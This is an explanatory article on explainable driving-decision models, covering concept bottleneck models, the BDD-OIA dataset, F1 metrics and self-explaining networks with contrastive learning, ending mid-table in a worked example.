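# Explainable driving-decision models: concept bottlenecks, self-explaining networks and the cost of explanation in accuracy

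## What does it mean for a driving model to explain its decision?

A driving-decision model is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a car's camera footage and outputs what the car may or should do next. An explainable driving-decision model also gives reasons that a person can read, such as "the traffic light is red" or "a pedestrian is crossing the street". Most networks give no such reasons. They turn pixels into a decision through millions of learned numbers that have no names, and engineers call such models black boxes.

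Engineers have built self-driving systems in two main ways. In a pipelined system, one stage detects cars, lanes and traffic lights, another plans the car's path, and a third controls the steering wheel and pedals. An end-to-end system is a single network that maps the image directly to a driving action, an idea that dates back to the 1989 network ALVINN. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches. In theory an end-to-end system can perform best, because intermediate steps can lose information about the scene but never add any. However, it needs a large network and a lot of data, and its decisions are hard to explain. With a pipeline, an engineer can look for the faulty stage after a failure. But one faulty stage can degrade the whole system, and each stage tends to become a research problem with its own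 leaderboard, where progress may do little for driving. The paper gives the example of detecting half-hidden pedestrians on the sidewalk.

Studies also differ in what they count as the decision. Some models predict which actions are permissible in a given image, allowing more than one answer: move forward, stop, go left or go right. Others predict a control quantity, such as the steering angle or the distance to the car ahead. Still others predict a trajectory, the car's path over the next few seconds. The last two kinds of decision are harder to explain, because a short phrase such as "the light is red" can fully account for a stop but not for a steering angle of 4.2 degrees rather than 4.6.

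An engineer can look for an explanation in a network that has already been trained. The usual tool is a saliency map, a picture of which image regions most affected a unit of the network. Saliency maps are attractive because they work on almost any network. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) argues that such methods can be unreliable and that nothing guarantees the trained network uses the properties a person would want it to use. For instance, a bright patch over a traffic signal doesn't show whether the color of the light mattered or only the presence of a junction.

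The alternative is to build the explanation into the model by making it compute human-readable properties of the scene, called concepts, on the way to its decision. A concept bottleneck model, one of the two main designs, first predicts labelled concepts and then predicts the action from those concepts alone.

Some models output explanations that their decisions do not depend on. Xu and colleagues' network, for example, predicts actions and explanations in parallel from the same image features. In *InAction*, Jing, Xia and colleagues describe a case in which this network predicted "forward" as its action and gave "traffic light is green" and "obstacle: car" as its explanations, with nothing to show how these led to the action. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the decision. A parallel explanation can be true of the scene without being faithful. There is more reason to consider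 a built-in concept faithful, because the model uses it to make the decision, although the concept's value may carry something other than its name suggests.

Engineers want explanations so that they can find and fix faults. The person at the wheel, whether a safety driver in a test car or the owner of a car that drives itself only under set conditions, has to be ready to take over and needs to know how far to trust the system. After a crash, investigators, insurers and regulators have to work out what went wrong and who is liable. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews most of these uses. If a car runs a red light while people are crossing, an investigator could use readable concepts to find out whether the model missed the light, the people or both.

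### Affordance models, the forerunners

Driving models with a readable middle step are older than the concept bottleneck model, which dates from 2020. Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, trained a network to estimate 13 quantities from a single image: the angle between the car and the road, the distances to the nearby lane markings, and the distances to the cars ahead in its own lane and the lanes beside it. They called these quantities affordance indicators, an affordance being a feature of the surroundings that bears on which actions are open. A short hand-written program then did the driving. Its steering rule fits on one line:

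steering = C × (angle − distance from lane center ÷ road width)

Here C is a coefficient that varies with driving conditions. A second formula set the speed from the distance to the car ahead.

The system was trained on 484,815 screenshots from 12 hours of a person driving in the racing game TORCS. It drove in the game without collisions, while a network that mapped images directly to steering often hit the cars in front. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the second network was trained on only about 80,000 images of driving in traffic.

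In *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*, Sauer, Savinov and Geiger (2018) extended the idea from highway driving to simulated towns. Their network estimated six affordances: whether a red light applied, whether a hazard called for an emergency stop, what a speed sign showed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the angle to the road and the distance to the centerline. The last two also depended on the route, because a car about to turn left has to follow a different line from one going straight on. In the hardest test, navigating among moving cars and pedestrians, the system reached its goal in 83 percent of episodes in the town where it had trained. A model trained to imitate driving directly from images did equally well there. In a new town under familiar weather, the affordance model succeeded in 64 percent of episodes, compared with 38 percent for the imitation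 model.

On the easiest task, driving straight, the affordance model did slightly worse than the rival in the new town. Sauer and colleagues traced this to a single weather condition in which trees cast shadows on the street. The shadows distorted the model's estimate of the distance to the centerline, and the car sometimes drifted off the road. A black-box model might have drifted in the same way, but it would have had no centerline estimate to inspect.

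### The BDD-OIA dataset

In both projects, the simulator supplied exact labels because it tracks the position of every lane and car. Photographs of real streets don't come with these labels, so people have to add them. Much of the research on explainable driving decisions relies on one set of labelled street scenes, BDD-OIA (OIA stands for "object induced actions"), which Xu and colleagues published in 2020.

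Xu and colleagues built BDD-OIA from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. They kept clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles, because on an empty road a car just moves forward and there is little to explain. The average image in BDD-OIA shows 8.0 pedestrians, against 1.2 in BDD100K. This left 22,924 five-second clips, which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled with 4 actions and 21 explanations. Xu and colleagues used only the last frame of each clip in their experiments, and most later work has done the same.

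| Action | Count | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 12,491 | traffic light is green; follow traffic; road is clear |
| Stop or slow down | 10,432 | red traffic light; traffic sign; obstacle: car; obstacle: person; obstacle: rider; obstacle: other |
| Left | 5,902 | no lane on the left; obstacles on the left lane; solid line on the left; on the left-turn lane; traffic light allows; front car turning left |
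| Right | 6,541 | the same six for the right |

Several actions and several explanations can apply to the same image. Each image has four yes-or-no labels for the actions and 21 for the explanations. In the table's order, the action labels [0, 1, 1, 0] mean that the car may stop or go left.

These marks record what the car could do, which is often more than what the driver did. For comparison, Xu and colleagues derived labels from the motion sensors in the original recordings, which show only the driver's choice. Of 11,236 training images, 6,773 were labelled forward, 4,258 stop, 111 left and 94 right. A network trained on such labels will hardly ever predict a turn, even where one is possible.

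"Left" and "right" each cover two maneuvers, turning at a junction and changing lane. Xu and colleagues planned to separate the two but merged them because the classes would have been too unequal in size. They describe the explanations for left and right as reasons why the move is *not* possible. "No lane", "obstacles" and "solid line" fit that description because they rule out a lane change. The other three explanations for each direction read more naturally as reasons why a turn is allowed.

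The counts for single explanations run from 7,805 for "traffic light is green" down to 154 for "on the left-turn lane" and 150 for "no lane on the left". Some of these counts are hard to believe. The published table has 5,255 cases of a rider as the obstacle and only 233 of a car, although the average image contains 11.8 vehicles. The counts may be matched to the wrong explanations, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reprints them unchanged. Even if the names are mismatched, a model has only about 150 examples each of a few explanations to learn from.

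The split is 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing, and the dataset's project page gives the same figures. Sawada and Nakamura give 16,802 training images and repeat the figure in a second paper, *C-SENN* (2022). That would bring the total to 23,644, so the figure probably has two digits swapped. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (2026) uses 22,835 images, 4,548 of them for testing. Published scores therefore do not all come from exactly the same test set.

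How crowd workers applied the labels matters for anyone who treats the 21 explanations as concepts. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), which uses nine of them, glosses the label "person" as "there is a pedestrian crossing the street", but the workers did not apply it that way. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) shows two images with pedestrians in view, only one of which has the label. In the other, the car had stopped for a red light, not for the pedestrians. A missing label may therefore mean that nobody was there, or that somebody was there but did not affect the car's decision. The same paper shows a frame with the label "rider" in which the rider is already far away. The label makes sense only in light of the earlier part of the clip, so a model that gets just the last frame cannot recover it.

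Other labels are too coarse to explain driving decisions. "Obstacles on the right lane" counts as a reason not to go right, but Jing and colleagues point out that a driver's choice depends on how far away the obstacle is. Sawada and Nakamura give two images with the same explanation, "obstacle: car". In one, the only permissible action is to stop, while in the other, stopping, going left and going right are all permissible. A rule that uses only the explanation therefore can't give the correct actions for both images.

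### Precision, recall and two kinds of F1

The plain share of right answers tells us little about rare labels. A model that always answers "no" to an explanation with 150 cases among 22,924 is right more than 99 percent of the time. Researchers therefore use precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

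F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both parts are high.

In a hypothetical test of 100 images, 90 permit only "forward" and 10 permit only "left". A model that gives one answer per image labels 88 of the forward images correctly and the other 2 "left". It labels 2 of the left images correctly and the other 8 "forward".

| | Correct "yes" | Wrong "yes" | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
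|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 88 | 8 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Left | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Mean F1 is the average of the per-class F1 scores, here (0.95 + 0.29) ÷ 2 = 0.62. Overall F1 is the average over all predictions. The model is right on 90 images, which score 1 each, and wrong on 10, which score 0, so overall F1 is 0.90. The ten left images have half the weight in mean F1 and a tenth in overall F1.

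When an image permits several actions, one can compute F1 for each image and average the results, or pool all the yes-or-no answers and compute a single F1. The two results can differ, although they agree in this example. Xu and colleagues' definition is too vague to tell which they mean. Mean and overall F1 still differ in their data. Their baseline, a standard image network, scored 0.755 on forward and 0.607 on stop, but only 0.098 on left and 0.108 on right. Its mean F1 over these four actions was 0.392, while its overall F1 was 0.601.

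The gap can be even wider for the explanations, because there are 21 classes and some are very rare. If the 150 cases of the rarest class fall evenly across the split, about 30 of them are in the test set. That class's F1 score still makes up one twenty-first of the mean F1 for explanations, the same share as the green-light class, which would have more than 1,500 test images.

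## How does a concept bottleneck turn a road scene into an action?

A concept bottleneck model treats the 21 explanations in BDD-OIA as a layer that every decision must pass through. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on knee x-rays and photographs of birds. Researchers had built similar systems for faces and animals as early as 2009, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea because they wanted a radiologist to be able to ask whether a model had found a bone spur, and what grade of arthritis it would give without one.

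The model has two parts. The concept predictor, g, takes the image x and outputs one number per concept. The action predictor, f, takes those numbers and nothing else:

action = f(g(x))

A pretrained network, called the backbone, turns the image into numerical features. A layer with one unit per concept (21 for BDD-OIA) uses these features to compute a score for each concept, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), converts each score into a probability between 0 and 1. The action predictor can be as simple as one weighted sum of the concept probabilities per action. With 21 concepts and 4 actions, this takes 84 weights and 4 constants. The sigmoid then converts each sum into a probability, and an action counts as permitted if its probability is above 0.5.

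Almost any end-to-end network can become a concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to match the number of concepts and add a term to the training loss that trains each unit to predict one concept. People label the concepts only in the training images, since the model predicts them itself on the road.

### A red light in the glare

Suppose a car approaches a junction at dusk, and glare makes the red traffic light hard to read. The numbers below are invented, and the model has only four concepts to keep the example simple.

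| Concept | Probability | Weight for "stop" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| traffic light is red | 0.2 | +4 | +0.8 |
| traffic light is green | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 |
| obstacle: person | 0.1 | +3 | +0.3 |
| obstacle: car | 0.3 | +2 | +0.6 |
| constant | | | −1.0 |
| **Score for "stop"** | | | **−0.7** |

The sigmoid turns −0.7 into a probability of 0.33, so the model does not output "stop". An engineer who replays the footage sees that the light is red and changes the first probability from 0.2 to 1. Its contribution rises from 0.8 to 4, the score rises to 2.5, and the probability of "stop" becomes 0.92. This manual change is called an intervention. It requires no retraining or reprocessing of the image, because only f has to run again.

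The engineer has left "traffic light is green" at 0.7, although the light is not green. Setting that value to 0 as well brings the score to 3.9 and the probability to 0.98. Koh and colleagues had the same problem with birds, where red wing and black wing are separate concepts, so they corrected related concepts together.

An intervention changes a number in the model, not the street, so it shows how the model's output depends on its prediction about the traffic light. It doesn't show whether that dependence matches how real traffic works. Koh and colleagues make this distinction.

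### Three ways to train it

The usual training objective for driving adds up two kinds of error over all training images:

loss = action loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

For yes-or-no labels, each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. In the junction scene, the missed red light gives a loss of −ln 0.2 = 1.61, whereas a probability of 0.9 would have given 0.11. The missed "stop" gives a loss of −ln 0.33, or about 1.10. The factor λ (lambda) sets how heavily concept errors count relative to action errors. With λ at 0.5, the red light adds 0.80 to the total. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds, and Sawada and Nakamura tried values from 0.1 to 3 on birds and BDD-OIA.

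Joint training minimizes this sum for both parts at once. An error in the action then changes the concept predictor too, so the concepts can shift toward whatever makes the action correct. Sequential training first trains g on the concept labels alone, then trains f on g's predictions. If g often misses cyclists, for example, f can learn to rely less on that concept. Independent training trains f on the true concept labels, so f receives g's imperfect predictions only at test time. As λ approaches zero in joint training, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary black box. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

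Joint training misidentified the species in 19.9 percent of the bird images, compared with 24.0 percent for independent and 24.3 percent for sequential training. Sawada and Nakamura chose joint training for their driving model because of this advantage. But joint training can do worse when people correct the model's concepts. On the x-rays, the independently trained model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections and more accurate than both once all ten concepts were set to their true values. Its final predictor had been trained on true values, so the corrected inputs resembled its training data. When λ was only 0.01, correcting the concepts of a jointly trained x-ray model slightly increased its error, because its units no longer matched their intended concepts well. An engineer who wants to debug a driving model by hand therefore has a reason to accept lower accuracy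 in exchange for a larger λ or separate training.

### Hard and soft concept values

The junction example passed probabilities, or soft values, to the action predictor. The model can instead round each probability to a hard value of 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Here, "red" becomes 0, "green" becomes 1 and both obstacles become 0. The score for "stop" falls to −3, a probability of 0.05, because rounding removes the small uncertainty about the light and the larger uncertainty about the car ahead, both of which had favored stopping. After the engineer corrects both light concepts, the probability rises to 0.95.

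Soft values usually make the action more accurate because they carry the model's uncertainty about each concept. But they can also carry information that the concept's name does not cover, which researchers call information leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists hard values and separate training of the concept and action predictors among the proposed remedies.

Interventions are also simpler on hard values. If f receives logits, a person can't enter "1" for yes, because a logit has no upper limit. For "yes", Koh and colleagues instead set the logit higher than 95 percent of the values seen in training, and for "no" they set it near the bottom of the range. Interventions worked better when they fed f probabilities, but the error on birds before any intervention rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent.

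### Why a parallel explanation can be ignored

Xu and colleagues' network uses the same labels and a training loss of almost the same form (action loss plus λ times explanation loss), but its parts are connected differently.

Concept bottleneck: image → features → concepts → action

Parallel explanation head: image → features → action, and separately features → explanations

In the parallel design, the network does not use the explanations to compute the action. If an engineer changes "traffic light is red" from 0.2 to 1, the explanation changes but the probability of "stop" does not. The explanations can still influence the network during training, because both outputs shape the shared features.

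A third arrangement gives the action predictor both the concepts and the image features. Correcting a concept then changes the action, but Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can change one concept in isolation. The features may still contain the mistaken reading of the traffic light.

Many recent driving models have this third arrangement, with sentences in place of concepts. They write out their reasoning, then predict a path from the text and the camera images. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, rewrote the reasoning of four such models before the path was computed, for example by replacing a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one about a clear road. Changing the meaning moved the paths much less than blanking the cameras did. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025)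 tested the connection through training and found that removing the written reasoning barely changed planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them a lot. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found that models which answered questions about causes in a scene more accurately did not predict better paths. So an explanation written before the action can be almost as loosely connected to it as one produced alongside it, as long as the model can also use the image directly to choose the action, which a bottleneck prevents.

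### Correcting concepts and locating faults

On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so this result is optimistic. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested imperfect corrections on a made-up task, sorting cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. The concept bottleneck model classified 84.5 percent of the robots correctly without corrections and 92.0 percent after every concept was corrected perfectly, while a black-box network reached 88 percent. With a simulated expert who judged each concept correctly 80 percent of the time, correcting every concept raised the model's accuracy to only 86.0 percent, while correcting a single uncertain concept raised it to 88.6 percent.

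People also have to use the option to change concept values. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants, who judged whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. About a third of those who could change concept values never did. In the sparrow study, participants were right 88 percent of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79 percent when they changed none. In the email study, where some concepts were vaguer, such as "operational tone", changing them made no difference. Among driving concepts, "traffic light is red" is as easy to check as a sparrow's striped chest, while "follow traffic" is closer to the email cues. Nobody has time to edit concept values in a moving car, so interventions are better suited to engineers reviewing recorded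 footage.

The bottleneck helps engineers tell perception faults from decision faults. If the car fails to stop at a red light and the value for "traffic light is red" is 0.2, the fault is in the concept predictor, and more training images with glare may help. If the value is 0.98 and the model still does not output "stop", the engineer should check the action predictor's weights. In the interview study *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), automotive engineers described how hard it is to find the source of a failure in a system that mixes learned models with conventional code.

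An engineer could also search a trained black-box network for signs of a concept. When Koh and colleagues tried this, they recovered the bird concepts with an error of about 9 percent, compared with 3 percent in the bottleneck models. However, the concept predictor in a bottleneck model is itself a black box, so the bottleneck does not explain why glare produced a value of 0.2.

### From a safety requirement to a concept

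Before a carmaker puts an automated function on the road, industry standards require an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Learned components make this case difficult to build. A written requirement may describe what a roadwork sign looks like, but with a black-box classifier, engineers can check only the final answers against that description.

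*Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) builds part of an assurance case around a concept bottleneck model. The example is a system that hands control back to the driver when it recognizes a roadwork sign. The model classifies photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign using 43 hard concepts for color, border, shape, numbers and symbols.

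The top-level requirement is "Roadwork signs shall be detected." For an ordinary network, this could be refined only into minimum recall and precision for that class. The concept bottleneck made it possible to add four requirements, each setting a minimum recall on roadwork signs for one concept: white background, red border, triangular shape and construction symbol. The system also checks its predictions against rules as it runs, such as that a sign must have exactly one shape and that it must have exactly one main color, and flags any prediction that breaks a rule. One priority-road sign, which the model misread as "no entry", broke both of these rules because the model had found neither a shape nor a main color.

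Researchers tested whether the labels followed from the concepts by sorting the 12,630 test images according to whether every concept was right and whether the final label was right.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

All 285 wrong labels came with a concept error, so an engineer would know to work on the concept predictor. The 57 images in the top right show that the model can also reach the right label with a partly wrong explanation. No image had a wrong label when all its concepts were correct, largely because each type of sign has its own unique set of concepts, which leaves only one possible label. The BDD-OIA explanations do not determine the action in this way, so a driving model would probably choose some wrong actions even when its explanations were correct.

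The best model missed only one roadwork sign. It detected the white background, red border and triangle but not the construction symbol, so it classified the sign as "yield". The concept values immediately show what went wrong. The runtime rules would not have caught the error, because a red-bordered white triangle without a symbol is a legal sign. The proposed measure of a failure's severity, the number of wrong concepts, would not have caught it either. That number was one, the lowest an error can have, although the system exists to prevent missed roadwork signs.

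Costa de Araujo and colleagues show that engineers can write requirements about concepts and test a model against them. The model's accuracy was 97.3 percent on average, compared with 99.1 percent for the ordinary network. They do not specify the minimum values, and their evidence comes from pictures of single signs. They doubt that the method carries over easily to pedestrians, whose defining features are much harder to list.

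### The cost of labels and the width of the layer

Skirzyński and colleagues say that a dataset with m concepts needs m times the annotation work. For BDD-OIA, 21 explanations on each of 22,924 clips come to 481,404 yes-or-no labels. The traffic-sign researchers avoided most of this work by labelling each type of sign once and copying the labels to all its images. They could do this because every roadwork sign has the same design. Junctions differ from one another, so their labels can't be copied in this way.

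The number of labelled concepts also sets the size of the bottleneck layer. Xu and colleagues' network summarizes the scene in 256 grids of 7 by 7 cells, or 12,544 numbers, while a concept bottleneck trained on the same labels has to pass everything the action depends on through 21 numbers. Sawada and Nakamura argue that having so few labelled concepts makes high accuracy hard to reach. Interventions cannot make up for a missing concept. When the robot task's concepts left out some foot shapes, Skirzyński and colleagues' model stayed about two points below the black box even when all the other concepts were corrected perfectly. BDD-OIA has no concept for an obstacle's distance, and adding one would mean going back over every clip to label it.

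## How does a self-explaining network find concepts without labels, and what does contrastive learning change?

A concept bottleneck can use only the concepts that people have labelled, whereas a self-explaining neural network (SENN) learns its own concepts from the images and the correct answers alone. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced the design in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*.

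They started from linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. People can read such a model because each input has a meaning and each weight shows how strongly, and in which direction, that input counts. A SENN keeps the sum but changes what goes into it. Concepts replace the raw inputs, since a single pixel means little, and a neural network computes the weights afresh for every image:

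f(x) = θ(x)ᵀc(x) = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)cₖ(x)

Here x is the image, c(x) is the list of k concept values, θ(x) is the list of weights and f(x) is the score for one possible answer. The explanation of a decision consists of the concept values and their weights. With 21 concepts and 4 actions, a SENN computes 84 weights for each image. The simple concept bottleneck of the previous section also has 84 weights, but it applies the same ones to every image.

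Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

loss = classification loss + α × reconstruction loss + β × stability loss

The classification loss penalizes wrong answers, and α and β set how heavily the other two losses count. The reconstruction loss measures how much the original image differs from a version that a second network, the decoder, rebuilds from the concept values alone. This prevents most of the image's content from being lost in the concepts. A further penalty keeps most concept values near zero, so that only a few concepts describe each image.

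This training doesn't name the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola looked for names afterwards by collecting the training images on which each concept had its highest values. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s, and another for 2s written in a particular style. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of animals and vehicles, the concepts mainly followed dominant colors and patterns such as stripes. The network classified one deer as a ship, and the explanation showed that the blue background had counted against "deer". That is useful for finding a fault, but "blue background" is very unlike the reasons a driver would give.

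### How the weights can bypass the concepts

In a concept bottleneck, information about the image can reach the action only through the concept values. A SENN has a second route, because the network that computes the weights θ(x) also takes in the whole image. That network could encode the answer in the weights even if the concepts carried no information about the image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without a further constraint the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They also rely mainly on the weights for the model's power. For CIFAR-10, the network that computes the weights has five convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for patterns), and the one that computes the concepts has two.

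The stability loss is there to restrain the weights. Suppose the whole image consists of one number x, the brightness of a red lamp between 0 and 1, and two models compute the same score for "stop":

| | Concept c(x) | Weight θ(x) | Score f(x) | Change in score per unit of x | Part due to the concept | Stability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | x | 4 | 4x | 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 4x | 4x | 4 | 4x × 0 = 0 | 4 |

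In model A, the concept's value changes with the lamp and its weight is constant. In model B, the concept is always 1, so its value gives no information about the image, and the weight changes with the lamp instead. Both models give the same score on every image, and only the stability loss distinguishes them.

For a real image, the loss compares two sets of slopes:

stability loss = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

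The gradient ∇ₓf(x) lists how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of how much each concept changes when each pixel changes. Multiplying it by the weights gives the change the score would show if the weights stayed fixed. By the product rule of calculus, the full change is

Σ θᵢ × (change in cᵢ) + Σ cᵢ × (change in θᵢ)

The subtraction removes the first sum, so the loss measures the second, which is how much of the score's change comes from changes in the weights. When the loss is zero, the model behaves like an ordinary linear model for small changes to that image.

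The stability loss restrains the weights only locally, so they can still differ completely between a junction and a highway. This is by design, since a model with the same weights everywhere would be less flexible. Training also computes the loss only at the training images, so the weights can be constant near each image and change in between. A stronger restraint may also reduce accuracy to some extent. On the digits, accuracy fell from 99.1 percent without the stability loss to 98.7 percent at the strongest setting, although a moderate setting improved it on some other datasets.

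Image-dependent weights also make interventions less informative. In the previous section's glare example, raising "traffic light is red" from 0.2 to 1 added 3.2 to the score for "stop" because the concept's weight was fixed at +4. Suppose a SENN had learned the same concept, but the glare had led it to assign a weight of only +0.5. The same correction would add 0.4, and the car might still not stop. The engineer would have corrected the concept but not the weight, which the network also computed from the misleading image.

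The stability loss does nothing to keep the concepts themselves stable. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) trained a SENN with 12 concepts on the digits, then searched for small changes to an image that would move its concept values toward those of a different digit without changing the answer. In one case, a slightly altered 9 had concept values close to those of a 2, but the network still classified it as a 9. The weights for that image had hardly changed. Since the 9 and the 2 had nearly the same concept values, their different answers had to come from the weights, so the weights determined much of the decision. Across the test set, an altered image's concept values were usually closer to those of an image of another digit than the concept values of unaltered images of the same digit are to one another.

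The most direct remedy is to use the same weights for every image. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) fixed each weight as positive, negative or zero and linked each class to about five of 50 features, so the stability loss is always zero. The model classified 85.9 percent of bird photographs correctly, compared with 86.7 percent for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the figures were 74.3 and 76.1 percent. Constant weights don't make the concepts steady, though. Zheng and colleagues also attacked a different model with constant weights, and its concepts were just as easy to disturb. The versions of SENN built for driving came before *Q-SENN* and kept weights that change with the image.

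### Fitting the network to street images

The original SENN is too large for street images. BDD-OIA's images measure 720 by 1,280 pixels, according to *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024). With three color values per pixel, each image contains 2,764,800 numbers, 900 times as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph. A Jacobian for 21 concepts has one entry per concept for each of those numbers, or about 58 million entries, and training has to compute a new Jacobian for every image. The decoder is also a problem because it is usually as large as the network that produces the concepts, since it has to reconstruct a full image from them. Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Learning Ante Hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, also say that SENN's extra parameters prevent its use with the deeper networks common in practice. Sawada and Nakamura could not run it on BDD-OIA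 or the bird images with a 32-gigabyte graphics card.

Their modified version, M-SENN, changes both parts. The concepts and the weights now start from the same features h(x), which a pretrained backbone computes. For BDD-OIA the backbone is Faster R-CNN, a network that draws boxes around objects such as cars and traffic lights, and its own parameters stay fixed during training. A single layer turns the features into concepts, and three layers turn them into weights. The stability loss then uses slopes with respect to the features instead of the pixels:

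stability loss = ‖∇ₕf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

The feature list has 2,048 entries, about 0.07% as many as the list of pixel values, so the Jacobian for 21 concepts shrinks from 58 million entries to about 43,000. The chain rule justifies measuring the loss at the features instead of the pixels, because the difference at the pixels equals the difference at the features multiplied by the backbone's derivatives. If the feature loss is exactly zero, the pixel loss is too, but if the feature loss is merely small, a backbone that reacts strongly to a few pixels can still make the pixel loss large.

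A discriminator replaces the decoder. This small network receives a list of concept values together with a list of image features, and training pushes its output toward 1 if both come from the same image and toward 0 if they come from different images:

discriminator loss = (output for a matching pair − 1)² + (output for a mismatched pair)²

Outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. To keep this loss low, the concepts have to carry enough information to tell one street scene from another. Together, the shared backbone and the discriminator reduce the number of parameters to about 38 percent of those in a model that joins the original SENN to a concept bottleneck.

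The discriminator needs less computation than the decoder because its task is easier. To redraw a junction, the decoder needs the position of every car, while the discriminator could match concept values to the right image using little more than the color of the sky. M-SENN's concepts were indeed hard to interpret. In their second paper, Sawada and Nakamura attribute this to the discriminator, whose true-or-false task makes it difficult to give similar scenes similar concept values. They developed C-SENN, the contrastive self-explaining network, to try to fix this.

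### Pulling images together and pushing them apart

Contrastive learning trains a network to produce more similar outputs for related images and less similar outputs for unrelated ones. C-SENN drops the discriminator, keeps the classification and stability losses, and adds two contrastive losses that act directly on the concept values.

The supervised contrastive loss comes from Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. For each image i, the images with the same label are its positives. The loss compares the concept values of i with those of each positive p and of all other images a:

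loss for image i = −(average over all p) of ln [exp(cᵢ·cₚ ÷ τ) ÷ Σₐ exp(cᵢ·cₐ ÷ τ)]

The dot product cᵢ·cₚ multiplies the two lists of concept values entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when the lists are similar. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches from distant ones.

Suppose there are two concepts and τ is 1. One image labelled "stop" has concept values (1, 0), another has (0.8, 0.6), and an image labelled "forward" has (0, 1). The first image's dot product is 0.8 with the other "stop" image and 0 with the "forward" image. The fraction is exp(0.8) ÷ (exp(0.8) + exp(0)) = 2.23 ÷ 3.23 = 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the other two images swap concept values, the first image is more similar to the "forward" image than to the other "stop" image, so the fraction falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17.

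Sawada and Nakamura print this formula without the minus sign, which is almost certainly a misprint. The two cases would then score −0.37 and −1.17, and because training minimizes the score, it would favor the wrong arrangement and push images with the same label apart. Their formula also doesn't show the step in which Khosla and colleagues scale every list to length 1. Without that step, a network can change the loss just by making all its concept values larger.

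The choice of positives matters more for explanation. C-SENN treats images as positives when they permit the same actions. Stopping for a red light and stopping for a pedestrian therefore count as positives, and the loss falls as their concept values become more alike. But a person who asks why the car stopped wants to tell these two cases apart. In the extreme, the concepts would only restate the action. Norrenbrock and colleagues call such features class detectors and regard them as a threat to interpretability. C-SENN applies its loss directly to the concept layer, whereas Khosla and colleagues applied theirs to an extra layer that they discarded after training, so it acted only indirectly on the features they kept.

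The other contrastive loss works against such duplication. It comes from *Barlow Twins* (2021), named after the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed that the brain organizes its sensory messages by reducing redundancy. The method makes two versions of every image and compares how each feature behaves across them. In C-SENN, one version is the original and the other is a masked copy. The number Rⱼₖ measures how closely concept j on the originals matches concept k on the masked copies, over many images:

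loss = Σⱼ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λ × Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ Rⱼₖ²

The first sum is small if each concept has the same pattern of values with and without the mask. The second is small if different concepts have different patterns. The following invented example has two concepts, three images and λ at 0.1, the value in C-SENN:

| | Concept 1, originals | Concept 1, masked | Concept 2, originals and masked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
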